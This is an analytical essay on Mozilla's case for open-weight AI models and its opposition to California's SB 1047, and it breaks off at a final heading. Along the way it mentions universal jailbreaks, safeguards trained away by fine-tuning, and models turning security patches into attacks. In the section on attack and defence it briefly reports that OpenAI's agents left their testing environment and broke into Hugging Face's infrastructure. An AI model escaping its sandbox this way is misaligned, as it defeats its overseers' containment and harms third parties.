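# Mozilla on AI regulation: the case for openness and the opposition to California's SB 1047

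## Who speaks for Mozilla, and what open AI means

Mozilla is a group of non-profit organisations and companies best known for Firefox, a free web browser. Since 2023 its leaders have taken part in a dispute over whether companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models should let anyone download them, and what the law should do about it. Mozilla holds that openness makes AI safer and prevents a few large firms from controlling it. In October 2023 it published a joint statement making this argument, and in August 2024 it objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models.

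Mozilla takes a moderate position on AI regulation. In *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to a group of US senators, Mozilla's president, Surman (2023), began by saying that AI needs regulation soon. He thought open and closed AI could coexist and even help each other. He worried about the wrong kind of regulation, above all a licensing system, which he expected to turn a handful of dominant companies into gatekeepers.

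### The organisations

The Mozilla Project began in 1998 as a community writing open source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share. The Mozilla Foundation, a US charity, followed in 2003. Two years later, the Mozilla Foundation (2005) announced a wholly owned subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, to make and distribute Firefox. The Corporation pays tax and does business like other companies, but it has no outside shareholders and exists to serve the Foundation's charitable purpose. It also brings in most of the money. In its strategy for 2026 to 2028, Mozilla (2025) said that about 85% of its revenue depended on search, which in practice means mostly payments from Google.

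Until June 2026 the Foundation owned the Corporation directly. Now a second charity, Mozilla.org, sits between them. According to Mozilla, it holds the operating companies and the trademarks, decides long-term strategy, allocates capital, and pays the Foundation an annual grant. The Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's board, and five of its nine directors also sit on the six-member board that Mozilla lists for the Foundation. The Foundation therefore still has indirect control of the Corporation, though Mozilla.org now makes the decisions about money.

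Mozilla Ventures, a fund Mozilla launched in late 2022, buys stakes in early-stage start-ups. Mozilla's *Building a balanced portfolio* contrasts it with Silicon Valley funds that seek only profit for investors, and lists trustworthy AI as one of the fund's fields. Mozilla.ai, a company Mozilla founded in early 2023, writes open source tools for developers who build with AI.

### The people

Mark Surman is the one constant figure. He ran the Foundation as executive director for 15 years, was its president when the 2023 debate began, and is now president of Mozilla as a whole. According to Mozilla, he sits on the boards of the Foundation and the Corporation. He is listed second on the joint statement of October 2023.

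Mitchell Baker, who co-founded Mozilla, signed the same statement while she was chief executive of the Corporation. Silicon Republic's *Mitchell Baker steps down as Mozilla CEO to become chair* (2024) reported that she gave up that post on 8 February 2024, after nearly four years. She said on the Mozilla blog that she would return as executive chair and represent Mozilla more in public, including on policy and open source. Mozilla (2025) announced new board chairs on 19 February 2025, and Baker left the boards of both the Foundation and the Corporation. Her statements belong to the first part of the debate, and she has been neither chief executive nor chair during the disputes of 2025 and 2026.

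Laura Chambers, a board member, replaced Baker as interim chief executive. Mozilla first expected her to serve until the end of 2024, but she stayed until December 2025 and then returned to the board. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, until then general manager of Firefox, took over on December 16, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025). Mozilla lists him as chief executive on its page about the Corporation.

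Nabiha Syed and Raffi Krikorian signed the 2023 statement before taking their current posts. Syed was then chief executive of The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology. She was executive director of the Foundation by February 2025. Krikorian, an engineer who had led Uber's self-driving car laboratory, joined the Foundation's board in 2023. In September 2025 Mozilla made him its first chief technology officer for the whole group, reporting to Surman.

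Much of the detailed argument comes from less prominent staff. Linda Griffin, vice president of global policy, works in the Corporation but handles public policy for all the Mozilla organisations. Nik Marda, technical lead for AI governance, presented Mozilla's case for public AI to Tech Brew (2024). Public AI means computing power, data and models that governments or non-profits pay for or run in the public interest, as an alternative to commercial ones. Mozilla's *Maximilian Gahntz* page lists him as the Foundation's AI policy lead and the writer of a post on openness in the European Union's AI Act. Joel Burke, a senior policy analyst, wrote with Jenn Taylor Hodges about Mozilla's advice to the White House in March 2025.

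Burke also argued against SB 1047 in the press. Andrews, in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, quotes him as agreeing with the bill's supporters that AI should be safe but disagreeing about how to achieve that. The letter to the bill's author carries no individual's name. Mozilla signed it with EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that trains open models, and Hugging Face, a company that runs the main website for sharing them.

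### From trustworthy AI to open AI

Before it took up open models, Mozilla set out two goals for AI systems in a 2020 white paper, "Creating Trustworthy AI". *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* (Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, 2024) looks back on what it proposed. The first goal was agency, meaning that people should control their own experiences online, with their privacy intact. The second was accountability, meaning that companies should answer for the harm their systems cause, whether through discrimination, misuse of data or unsafe practices. Mozilla proposed to pursue these goals by changing the norms of the people who build AI, making better products, raising consumers' awareness and strengthening regulation.

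Openness became central only later. Surman and colleagues write that they had "come to believe" in open source and broad access to the market as key ingredients of agency and accountability. They came to this view because leading AI companies had stopped publishing their research and started selling access to their models, while the largest technology firms invested in newer laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Mozilla saw this as a repeat of the late 1990s, when Microsoft nearly owned the browser market. Since Mozilla adopted openness as a means to agency and accountability, it is fair to ask whether any particular release gives people more control or makes anyone more answerable.

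Mozilla put this turn into practice with Mozilla.ai, launched on 22 March 2023, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Foundation provided an initial $30 million, according to Silicon Republic's *Mozilla launches $30m start-up to build trustworthy AI* (2023). Moez Draief, a computer scientist who had taught at Imperial College London, became managing director. Surman chaired a board whose other members were Karim Lakhani of Harvard and Navrina Singh of the company Credo.

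Surman and Draief (2023), in *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, described the aim as an open source toolkit that would give any developer AI that was trustworthy by default. The tools would go around models, most of which other people would have to build. They meant to begin with a "trust layer" on top of existing language models, such as software that helps people notice when a model's output is made up. They also hoped that Western governments would pay for research computing at a scale start-ups and non-profits could not otherwise afford, an early form of the public AI idea.

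That dependence has lasted. In its 2025 strategy, Mozilla admits that it has "yet to become a player in its own right" in open source AI. It lists several threats to its plans, including the possibility that large American companies and Chinese developers stop releasing open models, which would make the strategy obsolete. Mozilla also says there that Mozilla Ventures has invested in more than ten open source AI companies, including Hugging Face, and that Mozilla has supported EleutherAI.

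So Mozilla has a stake in the outcome, and its two co-signatories on SB 1047 are also its partners. This is a reason not to treat the three signatures as independent opinions, though it does not weaken their arguments.

### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the program and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Almost everything the finished model can do comes from its weights, so anyone with the file that contains them and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

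The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Other people can use the model only through a product, such as a chatbot, or through a paid interface that sends their text to the developer's machines and returns the answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

A small law firm that wants summaries of confidential case files could run an open-weight model on an office computer disconnected from the internet, so that no outsider sees the files. It could also keep the same version for ten years. With a closed model used over the internet, the firm has to send its files outside the office, the developer chooses which versions to offer, and the firm loses access if the developer withdraws the model or closes the account. Surman told the senators that people can run open models on their own devices, with private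 data, and send nothing to a third party. Mozilla supports llamafile, a tool for running models locally, and cites it as an early example of its work on open source AI. A laptop can run a small model, but the largest open-weight models need machines that few law firms would buy.

The firm could also train its copy further on a few thousand of its own past summaries, until the model's summaries matched the house style. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it usually costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the altered weights and can refuse a customer.

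Someone who adapts another organisation's model in this way is a downstream developer, and it can be unclear who is to blame if the adapted model causes harm. Surman imagined a mental health company that fine-tunes a leading laboratory's model into a chatbot that gives patients harmful advice. He would not hold either party wholly liable. The original developer is usually better placed to correct faults already in the model, such as bias or a tendency to produce false information, but other risks arise only from how the company chooses to use it.

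"Open source AI" is harder to define than "open-weight". Open source software is software that everyone is free to use, study, modify and share, and the source code is all they need to do so. A model has no exact equivalent of source code. The weights are enough to run and modify it, but rebuilding it or finding out what it learned from also requires the training code and the data. People disagree about how much of this a developer must release to call a model open source. Surman briefly and loosely defines open source AI as making components of AI, "from models to code to data", openly accessible, and he treats openness as a spectrum.

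In 2023 Surman warned the senators that some companies use talk of openness as a facade, and that not everything labelled "open" deserves the label. A year later, however, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) called the definition "tricky" and asked California to widen the one in SB 1047 to include models released with legal or technical restrictions. The two positions are compatible, since a developer may restrict a release in good faith to keep its use lawful and safe. But a wide definition also protects the companies Surman had in mind, and neither document gives a way to tell them from developers acting in good faith. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, issued one for AI. Mozilla endorsed it as "an important step" in a post listed on Mozilla's *Nik Marda* page.

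For the safety argument, whether a developer releases a model's weights matters more than whether the model is called open. Once the weights are released, outsiders can examine the model without asking permission. The weights are billions of numbers, so outsiders cannot read them as a programmer reads source code, but they can run as many tests as they can afford, look at what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, change parts of it and publish what they find. Surman cited researchers who used open models to develop an attack on language models' safety filters, then found that it also worked on popular closed chatbots.

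The developer also cannot take the weights back. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can correct it for every user at once, block the people who abuse it or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but every copy of the old one keeps working. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it, including people who want the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

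## The argument that openness makes AI safer

### The joint statement of October 2023

In early November 2023 the British government hosted world leaders at a summit on AI safety. Much of the discussion was about catastrophes that future models might cause, and some people who feared such catastrophes proposed rules that would have shut down open models. On the eve of the summit, Surman, his Mozilla colleague Ayah Bdeir and Camille François of Columbia University drafted an open letter in reply, according to *Openness as Antidote*, an account by Columbia's Institute of Global Politics.

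Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* argues that openness is "an antidote, not a poison" for safety and security. It concedes that malicious people can abuse open models and that unskilled developers can deploy them badly. But it says the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny have made technology safer "time and time again". The statement calls it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control can prevent society-wide harm.

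They wanted investment in openness to help independent researchers understand what models can do and what harm they cause. They also wanted it to increase public scrutiny, partly by giving regulators tools to monitor large AI systems, and to lower the barriers for newcomers who want to build AI responsibly. The last aim concerns competition as much as safety. Some of this can be done without publishing weights. A law could give regulators access to a closed model, and a company can let chosen researchers examine its weights in private.

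The statement also combines the modest claim that secrecy is not the only route to safety, which is easy to accept, with the much stronger claim that wider access makes AI safer. The stronger claim is empirical, and the signatories offered no evidence for it beyond the general appeal to history.

About 1,500 people had signed within a week or so, and the total later reached 1,821. Some had a commercial interest in open models: Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, three people from the French developer Mistral, and Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm a16z. Others were better known for criticising the technology industry, such as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. The digital ministers of France and Taiwan also signed. The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about "how open source AI should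 be managed and released". Lawmakers have to answer that question, so the breadth of the coalition is little help in deciding whether a particular developer should release a particular model.

### Openness by degrees

Surman and a co-author made the argument more carefully a week later, in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023). They presented open source as one of three ways to govern AI, alongside regulation and competition policy, and called it neither a silver bullet nor a danger. They complained that the summit had relied too much on companies regulating themselves. They accepted that bad actors could abuse open models, but thought proprietary technologies were "just as likely to be abused". They wanted governments to explore "responsible release" before shutting anything down. As evidence that openness helps, they noted that open source had already helped people catch critical bugs in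 AI development tools. Those tools are ordinary software, so the example does not show that outsiders can find and repair faults in a model's weights.

In February 2024 Mozilla and Columbia invited more than 40 researchers, developers and campaigners to the Columbia Convening to work out what "open" should mean for AI. The resulting paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), separates a model, which consists of data, code and weights, from the system around it, which may include a user interface, a filter for harmful content and a record of how people use it. A developer can make each part more or less open.

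They also argued that safety is more a property of the system than of the model, because a model rarely has enough information about its situation. A request to list the weak points in a company's network looks the same whether it comes from the company's security staff or from a thief. Someone who controls the whole system can check who is asking.

Mozilla still holds this view. In *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the framework published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026, François and her co-authors again declined to give a definitive list of what a developer must release. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Surman wrote that developers and regulators should weigh the trade-offs case by case. This advice is sensible but gives little help to a legislator who, like SB 1047's author, must put a single definition in a bill.

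The framework is most useful for honest deployers. A hospital that builds a product on an open-weight model can add filters to the product, restrict who uses it and keep records, which may make it as safe as one built on a closed model. But whoever downloads the weights also controls the system around them, and a criminal will leave the filters out. Safety then depends on what the model itself can do and how well the victims have protected themselves.

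### The case against releasing weights

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, stated the opposing case in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledged that releasing a model's weights has real benefits and that some safety research, including AISI's own, requires them. But a developer that releases the weights permanently gives up its control over misuse. If the model is dangerous, AISI concluded, release creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

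Safeguards inside the model do not solve this, because people who have the weights can train the safeguards away. Some developers also include few safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety non-profit SaferAI gave hacking and hazardous biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it refused none of them. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The contrast partly reflects the two companies' choices, since Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. A more careful company could have released an open model that refused these tasks, but users could still have trained it to comply.

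Critics can also question Mozilla's comparison with open source software. Much of Mozilla's confidence rests on that comparison. A stranger reads the software's code, finds the faulty line and proposes a correction. The maintainers accept it, and users install the update because the fault puts them at risk.

This works less well for weights. Basdevant and colleagues, who include Surman, admit that inspecting a finished AI system may not reveal what shaped its behaviour, and that there is no simple way to remove a piece of information from a model without retraining it. Outsiders often lack the training data as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Even a successful repair may not reach the people who matter most, because someone who wants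 a model's help with a crime has no reason to install a safer version.

Mozilla has also drawn a comparison with export controls on encryption in early web browsers, which it called counterproductive in *Releasing a new paper on openness and artificial intelligence*. But encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that is good at finding security flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

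### The reply from marginal risk

Mozilla's best answer to critics is that they compare open models with an imaginary world in which nobody can get help doing dangerous things. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sent a letter with nearly 50 signatories to the US Commerce Department, which was seeking public comments on open-weight models on President Biden's orders. According to Mozilla's summary, the letter asked the department to judge open models by the risk they add compared with closed ones, and to favour regulating harmful uses of AI over regulating the sharing of models. In its own longer submission, Mozilla added that openness improves safety by enabling more research and supporting independent scrutiny and oversight by regulators.

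The letter relied on work by researchers at Stanford and Princeton. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase risk relative to closed models or existing technologies such as search engines. If a model explains how to pick a lock, but a search engine can find an equally good explanation in seconds, releasing the model adds almost nothing to the risk of burglary.

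The same reasoning applies to safeguards, because those on closed models fail too. The Next Web reported that the research group Far.ai had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects. An attacker who can already trick a closed model gains less from an equally capable open one, but still gains something, because the trick may stop working on the closed model.

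The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that ran the consultation, received 332 comments and adopted a strict version of the test. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), its officials counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
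- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, including smaller AI models.
- It goes beyond the risk from open-weight models that are already available, since nobody can recall those.

NTIA decided that the evidence neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out future restrictions. It recommended that the government leave the weights unrestricted for now, watch for new dangers and measure how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Mozilla got the policy it wanted, but NTIA did not find that openness makes AI safer overall. Its officials also warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another that is just as unsafe.

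They also recognised a problem with waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so proof that a model was too dangerous to release may come only afterwards. That is too late for an open-weight model, so there is good reason to test such models more thoroughly before release.

### How far behind open models are

Open models are months behind closed ones, so defenders have only months to prepare for whatever the open models will be able to do. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from the day each major open-weight model's weights became public to the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index of benchmarks. Several leading releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came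 out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind.

Those figures cover general ability, and other measures give longer gaps. In AISI's hacking tests, the open-weight models tested in 2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, puts the hacking gap at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a gap of about four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

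Both sides can use these numbers. AISI sees the gap as a short period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Supporters of openness can reply that a national ban would achieve little. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi. If the United States had banned its developers from releasing weights in December 2026, attackers would still have had the stronger Chinese model. The gap does not measure how much attackers gain from a release, which also depends on whether they could already get past the closed models' safeguards.

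### Removing dangerous abilities before release

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before releasing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training and, for comparison, trained a version that kept it. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the comparison version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

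The cuts had a measurable effect, and the released model still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark. But the cuts undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, probably because much of a model's hacking ability comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The scores also don't show whether someone with the weights could restore the missing ability by fine-tuning.

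Moonshot aimed not to extend what freely available models could do, which is NTIA's third condition in practice. By its own measure it succeeded, because DeepSeek's rival open model had scored 85.7% on the same test. But if every developer compares its model with the latest open release, each can truthfully say it has added little while open models keep growing more capable.

Other precautions are possible. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected security partners access first. This resembles the responsible release that Surman called for in 2023. But Z.ai and Moonshot both acted voluntarily, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, thought Moonshot's frank account of its cuts was unusual for a model launch.

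### Attack and defence

Hugging Face provided the best recent example of an open-weight model helping defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents left their testing environment and broke into the site's infrastructure. Columbia IGP reports that Hugging Face could not assess and contain the intrusion with closed American models, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight one. The Next Web identifies it as GLM-5.2, the model that had refused none of SaferAI's tasks. The lack of restrictions that worried SaferAI may have made the model more useful in an emergency. The incident also supports the joint statement's more modest claim, since the agents that caused the harm came from a company that keeps its best models closed. It is only one case, though, and we cannot tell from it how often attackers benefit in the same way.

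Mozilla's own success in finding security bugs with AI came from a closed model. Its Firefox engineers had tried language models before, but the results contained too many false alarms to be practical. By early 2026 the models had improved, and the engineers had software that let a model write and run a test for each suspected bug, so they could discard those the tests did not confirm. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the engineers fixed 271 bugs found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 180 of which they rated as high severity. Attackers would usually need to combine several such bugs to take over the browser. Counting bugs from every source, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

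Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." The result supports giving defenders early access to powerful closed models more than it supports open models, since Mythos Preview, unlike the models the team had used until then, was not publicly available. It also shows the limits of public scrutiny. Anyone could read Firefox's code, yet two of the bugs had gone unnoticed for 15 and 20 years. Finding so many bugs required a much better tool, and more than 100 people worked on the fixes.

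Attackers can use such tools as well. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a security fix can appear in its code before users receive the update, and the fix may reveal the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks. Closed models and closed code present the same problem. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches, and from 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not available. The two sets of attacks differ too much for an exact comparison, but keeping the Windows code secret did not prevent the attacks on it.

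Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos Preview, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. Mozilla has the staff and the update system to respond by shipping its fixes faster, but many organisations do not. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If he is right, the added risk from open models falls mostly on institutions that are slow to update their software, which are also the least likely to have a team using the same models for defence.

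## Mozilla's objections to California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make the developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent him a letter about it on 8 August. Wiener announced his last major amendments a week later, so some of the letter's criticisms concern wording that the final bill no longer contained. The legislature passed the bill on 28 and 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

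### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". A model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

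Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, redacted where necessary. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

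Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a crime. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

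The developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. This mattered most for open-weight models. The developer had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not those others had downloaded. It still had to take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause critical harm, even if strangers had made them.

The Attorney General could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. Developers could not pass their liability on to users by contract. Open source licences usually disclaim liability for what users do, but that disclaimer would have been no defence.

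### The standard of care

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face supported the bill's goals and applauded CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and start-ups access to computing power. CalCompute was a modest version of the public AI Mozilla wanted. The final text only provided for a group to plan the cluster, and only if the legislature provided the money.

In general, the three organisations objected that the bill did not match responsibility to each party's ability to prevent harm. Their first specific objection was to the phrase "reasonable assurance". The draft required developers to provide reasonable assurance that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but said only that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The organisations asked the legislature to consult open source developers, academics and businesses, and then specify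 exactly what it wanted.

Wiener replaced the phrase with "reasonable care". Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described reasonable care in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as the most common standard in existing liability law. It means acting as a reasonable person would in the same situation. The amended bill also listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how thoroughly it had investigated the risks.

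This largely answered the objection, since courts have long experience with the new standard. Some uncertainty remained because AI developers have few settled safety practices for a court to compare. Under the bill, it also mattered whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. A company that published its weights might have looked careless next to one that could monitor its users and close their accounts, though none of these factors was conclusive.

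### Responsibility for what users do

The second objection was that no developer could honestly promise what other people would do with its model. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face compared an open model to a word processor, whose developer cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They thought developers could control their users only by seriously harming rights such as privacy. They particularly objected to a requirement to identify tests that would show a model was safe, especially when the requirement extended to the model's derivatives.

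The comparison is poor because a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities, and one ransom note does far less harm than a mass-casualty event. The bill addressed models that might give someone a dangerous ability they would otherwise lack. According to Calvin, the August amendments clarified that a developer was responsible only if its model had materially helped. If a criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch, the original developer was not to blame. The amendments also required developers to record their specific tests before release, rather than list them before training.

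The amended bill thus came close to the marginal risk test that Mozilla had urged on the Commerce Department five months earlier. It was stricter in one respect, because a developer could not excuse dangerous information from its model by showing that another covered model already provided it.

Supporters of the bill made a better argument for Mozilla's side. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 analysis by the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, pointed out that the original developer remained responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing power as the bill's training threshold. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after that much further training. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text.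 Yet OpenAI said its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. A tiny amount of further training might therefore undo the safeguards that the developer had tested.

Reasonable care is an easier standard to meet than a guarantee, but for some models it might have meant keeping the weights private. Supporters of the bill could accept that, on the grounds that a careful company should not publish a model that a stranger could cheaply modify to explain how to make biological weapons.

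Opponents feared that companies would hold back safe models too. *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (Brooks, 2024) warned that the bill might suppress open releases and so hurt the researchers and small businesses that depended on them. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which develops image models. This objection is stronger than the ransom note because it applies even if small developers have no legal duties. It was also serious for Mozilla, whose plans depended on other people's models. The bill never took effect, so any estimate of how many releases it would have prevented is a guess.

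Mozilla had earlier taken a more balanced view of liability. In his November 2023 submission to the Senate, Surman was sceptical of claims that the law should regulate only the companies that deploy AI. He wanted liability spread across everyone involved, without leaving open source developers "paralyzed by fear of liability claims". He also distinguished a small non-profit from a large technology company that releases open models as part of its business strategy.

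SB 1047 followed some of this advice by regulating the original developer and using cost thresholds that spared small organisations. But it gave almost all the new duties to that developer and none to most of the companies that would adapt the model, though existing law still applied to them. Mozilla was consistent in asking for responsibility to be shared more widely. The word-processor comparison went further by suggesting that the developer of a general-purpose tool should not be responsible at all for what users do with it.

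### Thresholds and small developers

The third objection concerned the Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator that could change the computing thresholds starting in 2027. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face expected computing to become so cheap that start-ups, researchers, and universities would soon pass the original threshold. They wanted the law to require regular updates, in consultation with the open source community and others, and to make regulators relax the rules as models proved harmless.

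This fear was mistaken in the case of models trained from scratch. The regulator could change the number of operations but not the $100 million minimum. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had noted in June that only the legislature could change the minimum, and the final text kept it for 2027 and after. If the cost of 10^26 operations had fallen to $5 million, a university could have used that many without coming under the bill.

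Mozilla had a point about fine-tuning, because the June draft set no minimum cost and the regulator could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold from 2027 far enough to cover small developers. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum, which no agency could change. They also abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave its power over thresholds to the existing Government Operations Agency. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open source community, had to approve the agency's rules.

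Under the final text, a university that spent $2 million on computing to fine-tune an open-weight covered model for medical research would have had no duties as a developer, because its spending was below the $10 million minimum. The agency could not have imposed any by changing the threshold.

A start-up that spends $12 million on fine-tuning the same model meets the cost test, but it is covered only if the fine-tuning also reaches 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $12 million buys only about 1.2 × 10^25, so the start-up is not covered either. It would be covered if computing prices fell by 60%, or if the agency lowered the threshold far enough. Mozilla's worry about the regulator still applied to such developers, but few small organisations spend more than $10 million on a single round of fine-tuning.

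A company that spends $150 million on training gets about 1.5 × 10^26 operations at the same price per operation, so its model is covered. If it broke the law and caused harm, the penalty could reach $15 million the first time and $45 million after that, plus any damages. It could publish the weights, but only after considering what other people might do to the model.

It is unclear whether the company would have been responsible for the university's version. Read literally, the final definition counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the university's copy and most others. This looks like a drafting error. The company could not safely have relied on it, because its safety protocol had to address the risks of fine-tuning regardless of how much the fine-tuning cost.

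The letter's last objection was that the bill defined an open source model too narrowly, by requiring that people be free to modify and redistribute it. The final text had no definition of open source. Its duties depended on computing power and cost, so a company could not avoid them by calling its model open, and nobody had to judge whether a licence was open enough.

### Mozilla's position after the amendments

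*A Conversation with Mark Surman, President of Mozilla* (Hendrix, 2024) records Surman's first reaction to the amendments. Surman liked CalCompute and thought the bill raised good questions about safety, but he called the way it was written "really speculative". He objected that small groups of open source researchers would be asked to predict how people might use their models. He knew about the new $10 million limit, but said Mozilla had not yet studied the changes and was not sure they were enough, though he added that "the intent is good".

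Andrews reported that Joel Burke, Mozilla's policy analyst, wanted lawmakers to address AI harms as they arise. That approach is reasonable for harms that someone can notice and correct, but much less suitable for the dangers SB 1047 addressed, particularly with open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall after the first disaster. Mozilla (2024) described the bill's harms as "as of now theoretical" when it published the letter. The hacking abilities that researchers measured in open-weight models in 2026 make at least the cyberattacks less theoretical.

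Mozilla had also criticised the bill in Semafor, The Hill and the San Francisco Examiner. After the bill passed, Mozilla thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but still expected it to harm open source and make AI less safe. Mozilla in effect asked Newsom not to sign the bill, urging him to "pursue alternatives that address concrete AI risks" without using the word "veto".

It specifically criticised only one provision, the Board of Frontier Models' oversight of the thresholds, which it said came "without statutory requirements for updating thresholds as AI proves safe". This was at best half right, because the final text required the agency to update the thresholds every year, consider the open source community's views, and target models that posed a significant risk. The text did not expressly require the agency to raise the thresholds when models proved harmless, but the minimum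 costs limited the damage if the agency did not.

Mozilla's statement did not mention those minimums. LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* reported Mozilla's argument that the fine-tuning rule could apply to many small open source developers. The bill's $10 million minimum makes that hard to believe. By then, Mozilla's best remaining argument was that large companies might publish fewer models for small developers to use.

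### The supporters' case and the veto

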